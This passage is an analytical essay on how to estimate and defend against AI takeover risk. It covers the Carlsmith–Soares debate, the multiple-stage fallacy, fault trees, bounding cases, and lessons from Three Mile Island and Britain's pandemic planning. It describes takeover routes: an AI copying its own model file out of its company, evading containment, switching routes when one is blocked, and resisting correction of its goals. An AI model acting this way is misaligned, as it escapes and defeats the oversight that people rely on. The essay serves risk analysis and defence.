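The product is about 5%. The six claims are much less specific than a route like Sable's, since they don't mention a virus, a stolen file or a particular company. Many different stories would make all six true. Even so, Carlsmith called the result a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the claims were false. For example, someone might build such an AI out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

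He didn't have much faith in the exact number. When he used his lowest and highest estimates for each claim, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He worried that the whole picture felt like "a very specific way things could go", and that such specific predictions are usually wrong. He thought he might also be biased because he discussed it most with friends and colleagues, who had often chosen their work because they were worried about AI.

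The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah tried the exercise without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and reported the result in the Alignment Newsletter. He got 3%, then decided that his probability for the fourth claim was too low and raised his estimate to about 4%. Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to above 10% by May 2022. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that the technology Anthropic and its competitors were building had a "double-digit" chance of destroying humanity's future.

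### The multiple-stage fallacy

Soares thought that Carlsmith's estimate of 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix. It claims that people will be able to build such AIs by 2070, that it will be much harder to make them safe than to make them attractive to deploy, and that the unsafe ones will disempower humanity. Carlsmith gave these claims probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. Soares gave them 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

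Routes that Carlsmith left out can't explain the gap, because both men were estimating the same three claims. They disagreed about how likely those claims were, and particularly about what would happen once unsafe AIs were in use. Carlsmith thought an AI might well do enormous damage before any AI was able to take over, and that people would then react strongly, as they did to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He could imagine international bans on further research if an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it.

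Soares agreed that this disaster might change people's minds, but he didn't expect to see one like it. He thought only a narrow range of capability would let an AI do trillions of dollars of damage but not take over. He also pointed to covid, which he called a $10 trillion warning about pandemics. He was willing to bet that governments still wouldn't stop gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous. Carlsmith found the covid example fairly compelling. He had already been thinking about raising his probability for the fifth claim, because AI might take over in more of the worlds where it does a trillion dollars of damage.

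Soares also objected to the method. Suppose someone is unsure about every step of an argument and gives each a probability of 50%. A three-step argument then gets 12.5% and a six-step one gets about 1.6%, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspected that it depended more on the number of steps than on the evidence. He noticed the same effect in his own estimate when he quickly assigned probabilities to all six of Carlsmith's claims and got 69% instead of 77%, though he hadn't changed his mind about anything.

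Yudkowsky named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares's example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%. Trump's win doesn't by itself show that Silver was wrong, because things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Silver's mistake was to keep the chance at about 50% for the later stages. A candidate who has survived three such stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance at the fourth should be well above 50%.

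Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes Yudkowsky's account of the fallacy, which has three parts. First, people don't adjust their estimates enough when they imagine that the earlier steps have happened, which was the mistake in the Trump forecast. Second, they forget about other ways to reach the same outcome that don't require every listed step. Third, they tend to choose probabilities near the middle, so listing enough steps can make almost any event look unlikely.

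Harms was replying to a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who estimated a 10% chance that nobody would ever build superintelligent agents. If somebody did, there was a 70% chance that ordinary training would make them safe enough, and if it didn't, a 70% chance that better methods would. If those failed too, there was a 60% chance that people would notice the danger and shut the AIs down, and if they didn't, a 20% chance that the AIs wouldn't be able to defeat humanity. The chance that none of these five things happens is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

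The blogger knew about the fallacy and said he hadn't committed it, because he had estimated each probability assuming that the earlier protections had failed. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake when they forget to multiply the probabilities. Psychologists have found that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen.

Harms replied that intending to take the earlier steps into account isn't the same as doing so. He thought the estimate also left out several routes. One AI might seize power even if nearly all the others were well behaved, or people might gradually lose their influence as AIs outcompeted them. The blogger had given deliberate misuse by humans a separate estimate of 8%.

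Harms also showed that the same trick can make a catastrophe look likely. To survive superintelligence for a hundred years, humanity has to survive it in each of those years. Someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 might think a 99% chance of surviving that year is reasonable. But if they choose 99% for every year, they end up with a 63% chance of catastrophe over the century.

### Which side needs everything to go right?

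Carlsmith had tried to guard against such effects by also stating his argument in terms of survival. Humanity survives if the AIs aren't feasible, if nobody has a strong incentive to build them, or if any of the other four claims is false. His estimates gave a 95% chance of avoiding this catastrophe. Soares wasn't reassured, because this restates the same calculation. Any one of the six ways to survive is now enough, so a person who gives each a 50% chance will conclude that survival is 98.4% likely.

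Soares suggested writing a conjunctive argument for survival instead. Suppose humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and are competent at it. An uncertain person might put these at 50%, 75% and 60%, which gives a 22.5% chance of survival. These weren't his real estimates. He wanted to show that modest-looking uncertainty can lead to a 5% risk or a 77.5% risk, depending on whether the argument multiplies the probabilities of the conditions for catastrophe or for survival.

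Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that humanity needs all three things. For instance, it might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or researchers who weren't especially competent might solve an easy version of the problem.

This objection changes what the arithmetic shows. If survival requires all three things, the chance of survival is at most 22.5%, and the risk is at least 77.5%. But if the three things are enough for survival without being required, the chance of survival is at least 22.5%, and the risk is at most 77.5%. If Carlsmith's six probabilities are right, the risk is also at least 5%. Someone who accepted both sets of numbers and the objection could conclude only that the risk is between 5% and 77.5%.

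The total risk therefore depends on whether takeover could easily happen if some of Carlsmith's claims were false. He thought it could not. Almost any scenario for this type of catastrophe involves huge damage and the disempowerment of humanity, and nearly all the usual ones also involve strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. There are exceptions, such as a world in which alignment is easy and people still get it wrong, but he doubted that they made up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. If he was right about that and about his 5% estimate, the total would be at most about 10%, which is double his estimate but far below Soares's.

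Carlsmith also defended multiplying probabilities when a claim requires several things to be true, such as a prediction that next New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought an argument about AI catastrophe needed at least about three claims, since reasonable people can be unsure about each of them for different reasons. Where one underlying factor connects several steps, he recommended making that factor a separate step. For example, a forecaster could have started by asking whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner, and then estimated his chances if he was and if he wasn't.

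Such a factor is harder to find for AI. Carlsmith suggested very fast progress, or society's general incompetence at handling danger. The difficulty of alignment and the arrival date of powerful AI seem mostly unrelated, but a forecaster could still link them, because if Yudkowsky turns out to be right about one surprising thing, people should probably trust him more about the next.

Soares's advice to consider a conjunctive case for survival seems right, as does Carlsmith's reply that someone must then show that each item on the list is necessary. Soares gave a longer list in 2022, after several people told him they couldn't understand his confidence in such an unlikely-sounding series of disasters. He answered that ruin was disjunctive, because many different failures could each cause it, and that avoiding it required a lot to go right. He argued that some way of using early AI to keep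 the world safe has to exist, and at least one leading organisation has to know about it and accept it. That organisation also needs enough time to build an aligned AI, and governments mustn't do anything that ruins the attempt. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

He acknowledged that the conditions were correlated, since a world competent enough to meet one would be more likely to meet the others, and he didn't get this number by multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent. However many conditions he listed, the chance of survival couldn't fall below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. The list therefore gives his argument only limited support. Most of his confidence has to come from his low opinion of how people will handle AI, which he supported with examples such as the American government's early response to covid.

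One critic complained that Soares had listed his beliefs without arguing much for them. Soares described few mechanisms, so readers could only judge by intuition whether each condition was necessary and hard to meet. The critic also thought that the American defence department, which seemed much more competent, would handle a threat from AI. The criticism is fair, although Soares had called the list a toy model and said that his real views were more complicated. Saying that ruin can happen in any of several ways doesn't make it likely. Someone who gives each of six independent ways to fail a 50% chance will get a 98.4% chance of failure, but the same method applied to six ways to survive would give a 98.4% chance of survival.

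### Routes that share a doubtful premise

Most takeover stories assume that an AI would be willing to push humanity aside if it could. The usual reason is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so AIs with very different goals would all seek it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad examines the main arguments for this idea and finds them too weak. He separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would be useful to many agents, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

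The case for takeover depends on the third claim, which doesn't follow from the others. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

One argument for the third claim is that training can give AIs goals that nobody intended. In one experiment, an AI trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves, and ignored the chests when there were plenty of keys. Thorstad accepts that this happens, but says that no known example comes close to the scale required, and that many involve very simple systems. Language models understand morality much better. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it said no and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because a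 model can know the right answer to a moral question without acting on it when it has real power.

The other argument is mathematical. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in certain simplified environments, the best policy tends to keep more options open. They shuffled the rewards attached to an environment's states in every possible way and considered the best policy for each arrangement. Switching an agent off leaves it with only one state, so under most arrangements the best policy is to avoid being switched off. They suggested that agents following the best policy would also tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

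Thorstad answers with a thought experiment that replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it has more options than the rest of the environment, so the same theorem implies that most agents should go there. Either that is true and there is an easy way to keep AIs from causing harm, or counting shuffled rewards is a bad way to predict what an AI will do.

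Thorstad prefers the second answer, because training doesn't produce values at random. For example, he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Someone could swap those two values in theory, but he doesn't think he came close to growing up with them reversed.

Thorstad doesn't discuss how to add up routes, but his argument matters for the total because many routes share a premise. The stories of Sable with its virus and Consensus-1 with its drones both require an AI that is willing to disempower humanity, as do most stories about hacking and persuasion. Someone who doubts that premise has the same reason to doubt all of them, and a hundred more stories that depend on it wouldn't make it more probable. The combined probability of these routes can't exceed the probability of the premise, just as the difficulty of alignment limited the total in the earlier example.

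It's still unclear how high the ceiling is. Thorstad argues that nobody has established the premise, but he doesn't show that it's false or give it a probability. He also examines a claim about a wide range of intelligent agents, while Carlsmith's fourth claim is only about *some* of the AIs that people deploy. If one power-hungry AI could be enough, as Harms suggests, the danger would remain even if the premise were false of nearly every AI.

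Other routes to catastrophe don't require AIs to seek power for themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki list harmful use by people, failures inside organisations, and competition that pushes companies or countries to deploy unsafe systems. Because these have different causes, they can add to the total risk. But an estimate of takeover risk should count only those that end in AI takeover, and not all of them do.

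## When do lessons from one route carry over to others?

Suppose an AI company studies the Sable story and decides to guard its model files much better. The added security would help against Sable and any other AI that needs a copy of itself outside the company's control, whether it then plans to hack power grids, pay helpers or design viruses. It would not help against an AI that a government deliberately puts in charge of its army.

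Guarding the files helps against so many routes because they all require getting a copy out, which makes it a *shared step*. A lesson can also carry over from a *bounding case*, a route at least as demanding as the others in every respect that matters, because a defence that handles it handles them too. But in both cases, an AI that finds one route closed may switch to another, and this *substitution* can undo the benefit.

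### How fault trees reveal shared steps

Engineers at Bell Labs introduced the fault tree, a diagram of the ways in which something can go wrong, in the early 1960s while analysing a ballistic missile (Ruijters and Stoelinga, *Fault Tree Analysis*). The analyst starts with one unwanted outcome, the *top event*, and works backwards in small steps. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) gives the example of a dry tap. The immediate cause is either that the tap is clogged or that no water is reaching it, though the original reason may be that the water company has turned off the supply. If the tap works, the analyst asks the same question about the pipe, then about the valve behind it, and stops at causes that need no further explanation.

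A fault tree connects events through two main kinds of junction, called gates. Any one event below an OR gate is enough to cause the event above it, whereas all the events below an AND gate have to happen to cause the one above. The tree therefore represents nested disjunctive and conjunctive claims.

Suppose takeover (D) happens if an AI gets out of its company's control (A) and then either seizes vital computer systems (B) or wins over enough people (C). In the notation of fault trees, a dot means "and" and a plus sign means "or", so

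D = A · (B + C) = A · B + A · C.

The right-hand side lists the *minimal cut sets*, the smallest sets of events that together cause the top event. The two sets, {A, B} and {A, C}, are each a route with everything inessential removed. A is in both, so preventing A prevents D. If only B is prevented, A and C can still cause D.

Engineers also look for *minimal path sets*, the smallest sets of events whose absence guarantees that the top event won't happen. In this example, they are {A} and {B, C}. Defenders who can't prevent A can still succeed, but only by preventing both B and C.

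This is easy to see with three events, but larger systems can be misleading. Ruijters and Stoelinga describe a computer with two processing units, either of which can keep it running if the other fails. Each unit has its own processor, but they share one power supply and three memory modules. Both units stop if the power supply or two of the modules fail. The computer also stops if its bus, the circuit connecting its parts, fails. That gives six minimal cut sets: the bus, the power supply, the two processors together, and each of the three pairs of memory modules. Someone who relied on the second unit as a backup might not notice that one faulty power supply could stop both.

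Even so, improving the power supply that the two units share would close only one of the six routes to failure. The only condition in all six cut sets is that the computer is in use, because people can repair faults during scheduled downtime without anything going wrong.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for one type of AI disaster. People build a "seed AI" that can improve itself. It becomes superintelligent and able to dominate the world, and then uses that power to cause a global catastrophe. For this to happen, six conditions must all hold:

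- It is possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself.
- People create a seed AI.
- Containment fails, so that the AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
- Human attempts to make its goals safe fail.
- The AI doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

Barrett and Baum don't list cut sets, but every cut set of their tree has to satisfy all six conditions. Reliably preventing any one of them would therefore prevent every catastrophe in the tree, including some that nobody has imagined. Under "people create a seed AI", for example, the tree has seven branches. One is a complete emulation of a human brain, another is an AI that is good at little except AI research, and three are catch-alls for designs that don't fit elsewhere. If containment worked on any seed AI, its designers wouldn't need to know which branch the AI came from. (RAND's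 four requirements would be just as valuable if every route had them.)

Some of the six conditions are much more useful to defenders than others. Nobody can change whether self-improvement to superintelligence is possible. Deterrence may not help either, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that nothing could deter an AI with a decisive advantage.

Preventing people from creating a seed AI would work, but it may take several different defences. Barrett and Baum consider review boards that could stop dangerous research projects. They suggest that a board might do well against an AI modelled partly on the brain, which could require a large dedicated project, and less well against one that emerges from existing networks such as the internet. "People create a seed AI" is presented as one shared step, but it covers seven different things. People looking for a good place for a defence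 need to describe the step narrowly enough that one action would block it, and then check that the other routes still need the step as described.

It also matters whether the steps are joined by an "or" gate or an "and" gate. Barrett and Baum describe the gate under "containment fails" both ways. They first say that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the measures for holding a finished superintelligence fail. In the next sentence, they say that the AI gains its advantage only if it becomes superintelligent and nothing contains it afterwards. Defenders have to both limit self-improvement and contain a superintelligence if the gate is "or", but either is enough if it is "and". "And" makes more sense, because a superintelligence can't escape before it exists.

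In the part of the tree that covers the AI's goals, two gates are deliberately labelled "AND/OR?" because nobody knew whether safe goals would require precautions both before and during self-improvement, or whether either would be enough. Leaving this open is more honest than guessing, but it means a safety team can't use the tree to find out whether its preferred precaution would be enough by itself.

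The tree may also omit routes that don't include a shared step. Yudkowsky and Soares's sketch of a world that slowly hands its economy to AI might never involve a seed AI, so containing seed AIs might not prevent it. Whether lessons carry over also depends on the tree's top event, the outcome whose causes it traces. Barrett and Baum assume, for the sake of analysis, that losing control to a superintelligence isn't a catastrophe in itself. An AI that ruled people against their wishes but did them no further harm would have taken over without causing a catastrophe in Barrett and Baum's sense, so deterring an AI from causing a catastrophe wouldn't necessarily prevent it from taking over.

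### Can one case stand for the rest?

Social scientists have a similar problem when they study one town or company and want to draw conclusions about others. In 1975 the political scientist Harry Eckstein argued that a single well-chosen case, which he called "crucial", could test a general theory. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*, uses the term "critical case" and gives the example of a clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents in workplaces were causing brain damage. The clinic chose a workplace that followed all the safety rules, rather than a representative sample. If workers there had brain damage, workers at less careful workplaces probably did too.

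This reasoning works in only one direction. If the clinic had found no brain damage, it would have learned little about workplaces with worse air. To show that something happens almost everywhere, a researcher should therefore look where it is least likely, and to show that it doesn't, where it is most likely. The sociologist John Goldthorpe and his colleagues doubted that well-paid workers were losing their working-class identity. They went to Luton, a prosperous English town where the theory was as likely to hold as anywhere, and found a distinct working-class culture even there. Levy's *Case Studies* includes both "most likely" and "least likely" cases among the designs available to researchers.

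A company can apply the same reasoning to defences by testing a bounding case. Suppose it hires experts to steal one of its model files, tells them exactly how the safeguards work, and gives them more access than any of its models has. If they can't get the file out, a model with the same skills and less access shouldn't be able to either. The test covers many methods of theft because the experts can use any they like. If they succeed, the company can't conclude that a much weaker model would.

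Sable may not be usable in the same way. Although Sable is extremely capable and Galvanic is fairly careful, much like the clinic's model workplace, a defence that could stop Sable might not stop every less clever AI.

But Sable is an easy case in other respects. It has to hide, because people would try to stop it if they knew what it was doing. An AI that gradually gained power because companies and governments kept giving it more work would have nothing to hide. The alarms that might have caught Sable stealing its own file would not go off, and many people would resist switching the AI off because their jobs or profits depended on it. Sable is faster and more cunning, but it would be harder to get people to act against the slower AI, so neither is a bounding case for the other.

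To choose a bounding case, a researcher has to know beforehand which respects matter and how the cases rank in each. Flyvbjerg himself misjudged this when he chose the Danish city of Aalborg for a study of rational planning and political power. Planning was stronger there than anywhere else in Denmark, so he reasoned that if power could defeat it in Aalborg, power could probably defeat it anywhere in the country. Halfway through, he discovered that the local Chamber of Industry and Commerce was also much more powerful than its equivalents elsewhere. This made Aalborg an easy case in that respect, so it couldn't support the general conclusion.

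Flyvbjerg hadn't expected this because researchers had studied local planning far more than local power. People who study AI takeover could easily make the same mistake, since they know much more about how to measure an AI's skill at hacking than about how a government would behave once it depended on AI. Flyvbjerg says there is no reliable method for finding critical cases and that finding them takes experience. Nobody has experience of AI takeovers, so a claim that a whole takeover scenario is a bounding case deserves more suspicion than a claim about a narrow task such as stealing a file.

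One could also study the most extreme case, an AI that is better than people at everything and can use any route. A defence that held against it should also hold against weaker AIs with the same opportunities. But if no defence held, researchers would learn very little about what would work against the weaker ones.

### What if the AI switches routes?

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, describes a problem with banning particular behaviours. Suppose an AI judges X the best option, and its designers add a penalty they think covers everything like X. The AI may then choose the option most similar to X that doesn't trigger the penalty. This new option may be just as dangerous, according to *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. The AI was presumably trying X because X scored highly on whatever it was maximising, and a ban doesn't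 change that goal.

Routes that are close substitutes tend to need many of the same steps, which is a reason to block those steps instead of listing forbidden acts. For example, if designers forbid an AI from sending a copy of itself to an outside computer, it could instead send a short program that rebuilds the copy from pieces. The rule wouldn't catch this, but a strict limit on how much data can leave the company might stop both.

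More distant substitutes are harder to deal with. Suppose there are four mutually exclusive routes to takeover and each has a 3% chance of succeeding, for a total of 12%. The benefit of a defence depends on how many routes it affects and on what the AI does next:

| Defence | Total risk if the AI doesn't switch | Total risk if it switches and does equally well |
|---|---|---|
| Close one route | 9% | 12% |
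| Halve the chance of a step that all four routes need | 6% | 6% |
| Halve the chance of a step that three routes need | 7.5% | 12% |

Closing one of the four routes lowers the total chance of takeover by 3 percentage points, but the chance rises by the same amount if the AI switches to another route and does equally well there. Halving the chance of a step common to all four routes halves the total, and switching doesn't help the AI because it meets the same obstacle on each route.

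If only three routes need the step, each of those falls to 1.5% and the fourth stays at 3%, for a total of 7.5%. The defence then prevents takeovers that made up 4.5 percentage points of the original total, but an AI blocked in those cases may try the fourth route instead. If it succeeds there a third of the time, the total rises to 9%. If it always succeeds, the total returns to 12%.

The right-hand column is close to the worst case. If an AI was already choosing the best route open to it, closing that route can't improve its chances and will usually lower them. Switching routes also takes time and gives people another opportunity to notice. But if the AI preferred its first route only because it was slightly easier, closing it achieves very little.

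The 6% figure depends on there being no fifth route. A fifth route that avoids the shared step might have a negligible chance of being used today only because the other four are easier, and it could become the best option once they are harder.

An AI might also try the same step again. If a new safeguard cuts the step's chance of success from 80% to 40%, an AI that can make three independent attempts still has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. The safeguard helps much more if people notice the first failed attempt and respond.

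### Accidents and adversaries

Fault trees come from fields in which the causes of failure don't react to the defences. Replacing a faulty valve doesn't make the pump next to it more likely to break. NASA's handbook measures the value of preventing an event by setting its probability to zero and calculating how far the probability of the top event falls, with all the other probabilities held constant. The left-hand column of the table shows this calculation. Against an adversary, an analyst also has to estimate how the other probabilities will change in response.

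The handbook reports that in many past analyses, fewer than 20% of the basic events contributed more than 90% of the probability of the top event. With a machine, engineers can therefore concentrate on a few parts and mostly ignore the rest, but a thoughtful adversary would focus on the parts they ignored.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which followed a workshop with 22 experts, discusses this difficulty. Classical methods assume that analysts can identify most of the ways a system might fail before it does. That assumption is more realistic for reactors and rockets than for general-purpose AI systems, some of which might deliberately evade safeguards. One proposed alternative is the Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make others more or less probable. It can include defenders and their controls, but a standard network can't contain loops,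 so it can't directly represent an AI and its defenders repeatedly responding to each other.

Some AI failures involve no adversary. Convergence Analysis, a research group, describes a scheme by Kilian and colleagues that sorts AI risks into accidents, misuse, "agential" risks from the AI's own behaviour, and "structural" risks from circumstances such as competition. A coding error that gives an AI the wrong goal starts as an accident, and fixing it doesn't make other errors more likely. But people who misuse AI can look for another method when one fails, and so could an AI that seeks power in pursuit of its own goals.

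The same failure can therefore begin as an accident and become a conflict with the AI. If a company finds the coding error before it runs the AI, ordinary engineering is enough to fix it. Once the AI is running and has a reason to keep its wrong goal, it may try to stop the company from correcting that goal. Lessons from the coding error might help prevent similar errors, but they won't necessarily help the company deal with an AI that already has the wrong goal.

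Structural risks can involve substitution even if nobody wants a catastrophe. Suppose a regulator stops one company from selling an unsafe system. Its customers may buy a similar one from a company in another country, which may leave the total danger almost unchanged. The buyers would have bypassed a defence against takeover without meaning to. A rule that applied to all sellers would be more like a defence at a shared step.

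Something that looks like substitution can also happen without any planning. An early chess program might keep throwing its queen away on the right edge of the board because of a flaw in how it evaluates positions. If its programmers forbid that move, it may throw the queen away on the left edge instead, because the flaw is still there. Fixing the flaw would solve both problems.

An AI's ability to switch to another route when one is closed depends on how capable it is. A weak AI might not notice that a route is closed, or might be unable to use another, so closing one would reduce the risk by nearly the full 3 percentage points in the four-route example. A more capable AI could find more alternatives and carry them out better, so the same defence might barely reduce the risk.

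## What happened when other fields planned around one disaster?

Nuclear engineers and public health officials each prepared at length for one disaster, assumed that this would also cover others, and then faced one it didn't cover. They could therefore check their planning against a real disaster, which nobody can do with the lessons of an AI takeover story.

### The large break and the small leak

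A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the fragments of split uranium atoms keep decaying. Without enough cooling water, the fuel can melt. American regulators and engineers therefore looked for the worst possible equipment failure, and one of their main answers was a sudden break in one of the huge pipes that carry the water. The break became a *design-basis accident*, which a plant's designers have to show the plant can withstand.

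*The Need for Change* (1979), the Kemeny Commission's report on the accident at Three Mile Island, describes how people became preoccupied with large breaks. They treated the large break as a bounding case, believing that if a plant could control one, they needn't worry about analysing "less important" accidents.

A large break is more demanding than a small leak in that the water escapes much faster. But it is simpler for the control room operators, because they have no time to act and engineers therefore build equipment that responds automatically. A small leak can go on for hours, and the outcome may depend on whether the operators understand what is happening.

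A small leak can also be harder to understand. Reactors like the one at Three Mile Island keep their cooling water under high pressure so that it doesn't boil. A tank called the pressuriser, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, controls the pressure. If steam leaks from the top of this tank, the pressure falls and water elsewhere in the system starts to boil. The steam bubbles take up room and push water into the pressuriser, so the level in the tank can rise while the reactor is losing water.

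Early on 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the top of the pressuriser at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, opened to lower the pressure, as it should, and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, so the operators thought it was shut. No instrument showed how much water was in the core. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the operators judged this from the water level in the pressuriser, which was high.

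Emergency pumps had come on automatically. The operators had learned never to let the pressuriser fill completely, so they cut the pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones. The leak lasted over two hours, and much of the core was uncovered for long periods. The Kemeny Commission concluded that if the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived undamaged even with the valve stuck open.

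So the plant had equipment that could handle the leak, but its operators couldn't recognise one. The Kemeny Commission blamed poor training, confusing procedures and a badly designed control room. It also suggested that the designers had neglected the operators' needs "perhaps" because they were concentrating on accidents too fast for operators to affect. The commission offered this explanation tentatively, and the focus on large breaks was only one of several causes.

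The effect on hydrogen is easier to trace. When the NRC licensed the plant, it agreed with the owners that a large break wouldn't produce a significant amount of hydrogen in the reactor building for weeks. In the first ten hours of the real accident, hot steam reacted with the metal around the fuel and made enough hydrogen to burn or explode inside the building. The people managing the accident weren't prepared for it.

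One hypothetical accident had also shaped the plans for protecting the public. The owners calculated how much radiation a very serious accident would release, and drew a zone covering everywhere that a person would receive an extremely large dose. The zone reached only two miles from the plant. During the real accident, which was far less serious, NRC officials considered evacuating people as far as 20 miles away. No community within five miles had an emergency plan. The Kemeny Commission recommended abandoning the zone and calculating the effects of a variety of accidents, particularly smaller, more likely ones.

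### The warnings before Three Mile Island

In September 1977 the same type of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators there also misread the rising water level and interfered with the emergency cooling. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned the company that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility raised similar concerns. None of this led to new instructions for the operators at Three Mile Island.

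Researchers had estimated the danger of small leaks even earlier. In the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a team under Norman Rasmussen of MIT used fault trees and related diagrams to screen thousands of possible accidents. For reactors of the general type used at Three Mile Island, they estimated these chances per reactor per year:

| Size of the hole | Chance of a break | Chance of a break that melts the core |
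|---|---|---|
| ½ to 2 inches across | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| More than about 6 inches across | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 330,000 |

On these figures, about 2% of small breaks would lead to a melted core, compared with about 3% of large ones. A large break was slightly more dangerous once it had happened. But small breaks were ten times as common, and the emergency cooling for them wasn't much more reliable, so they accounted for far more of the risk. (Later evidence made the large break look even less likely. NRC staff note in *Issue 141* that engineers have come to accept that large, high-quality pipes leak before they break.)

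The NRC did not systematically use these results when it reviewed designs. The study had a hostile reception, partly because of flawed calculations and unsound comparisons with other risks, and the NRC partially rejected it in 1979. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the accident at Three Mile Island helped restore the study's reputation. The Kemeny Commission noted that American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years, and concluded from the study's figures that people should have expected an accident of this kind in that time.

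One of the commissioners, a nuclear engineer, stressed in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* that experts had analysed and predicted this type of accident beforehand. The problem was how accidents were ranked. Once people treated the large break as the worst case, they had a reason to pay less attention to accidents ranked below it, even when warnings about them were correct.

Adding one small break to the list might not have been enough. The plant's safety analysis included some small breaks, but not very small ones. According to an article from the American Nuclear Society, a stuck valve makes the plant behave very differently from the cases in that analysis. The effects of a small break depend on where the hole is as well as how big it is.

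### What the large-break design still protected

Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the plant. The Kemeny Commission found that 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, while about 7.5 million remained in the cooling system and another 10.6 million in the water on the floor of the containment building, the thick, nearly airtight structure around the reactor. It estimated that the accident would cause an average of 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles.

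Engineers had designed the containment building to hold the steam from a large break. It also withstood the burning hydrogen, which they hadn't expected so soon. The building helped in an accident its designers had neglected because, whatever damages the fuel, the radioactive material normally has to get through the building to reach the public. The Kemeny Commission calculated that the building and the rock beneath it would probably have held back most of the radioactivity even if the core had melted through the reactor vessel, though it couldn't be certain.

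Some routes didn't involve even this step. Most of the radioactivity that escaped was gas that travelled through pipes into a neighbouring building and out through its vents. Rasmussen's team had found a more dangerous bypass in the plant they studied. Two valves in a row kept high-pressure water out of a weaker pipe that led outside the containment building. If both failed, the pipe would probably burst, the core could melt, and the radioactive material would have a direct way out. This was much less likely than a core melt from a small leak, but it accounted for most of the chance of a very large release. The team calculated that testing the valves monthly would make the double failure about 20 times less likely.

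The accident most likely to melt the plant's core was therefore different from the one most likely to expose people nearby to harmful radiation, and neither was the large pipe break.

### Britain's influenza plan

Heather Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024), the first report of the public covid inquiry she chairs, concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic", though in 2019 many people thought it was one of the best-prepared countries. The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and was about influenza. Hallett found that ministers and officials virtually abandoned it as soon as covid arrived.

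British officials planned for each type of emergency using a "reasonable worst case", a scenario meant to be challenging but plausible. In 2019 they had two for infectious disease. In the first, an influenza pandemic made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. In the second, a new disease other than influenza made about 2,000 people ill and killed 200. They based the second entirely on SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003.

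Nothing on the list covered a new disease that wasn't influenza and that spread to millions of people. Officials assumed that influenza represented all large pandemics well enough. Covid had killed more than 225,000 people in Britain by June 2023, which is over a quarter of the deaths in the first scenario and more than 1,000 times those in the second. (The numbers aren't quite comparable, since covid killed that many despite lockdowns and vaccines, while the influenza figure left out any countermeasures.)

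Influenza was a reasonable bounding case for the number of sick and dead, but the SARS and influenza scenarios also assumed different things about what people could do. In the SARS scenario, health workers brought the outbreak under control by tracing the contacts of infected people. In the influenza scenario, the disease spread through the population and the government dealt with the consequences. No scenario required officials to trace contacts during an outbreak of pandemic size, so they didn't build a tracing system that could expand to that scale.

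Hallett found that Britain also lacked plans for mass testing and for isolating infected people. Officials hadn't assessed what a lockdown would do to the economy or to vulnerable people. National income fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of lockdown. For years the government said in its risk assessments that there was a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked for it, received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own use, and wasn't satisfied that a national one had ever existed.

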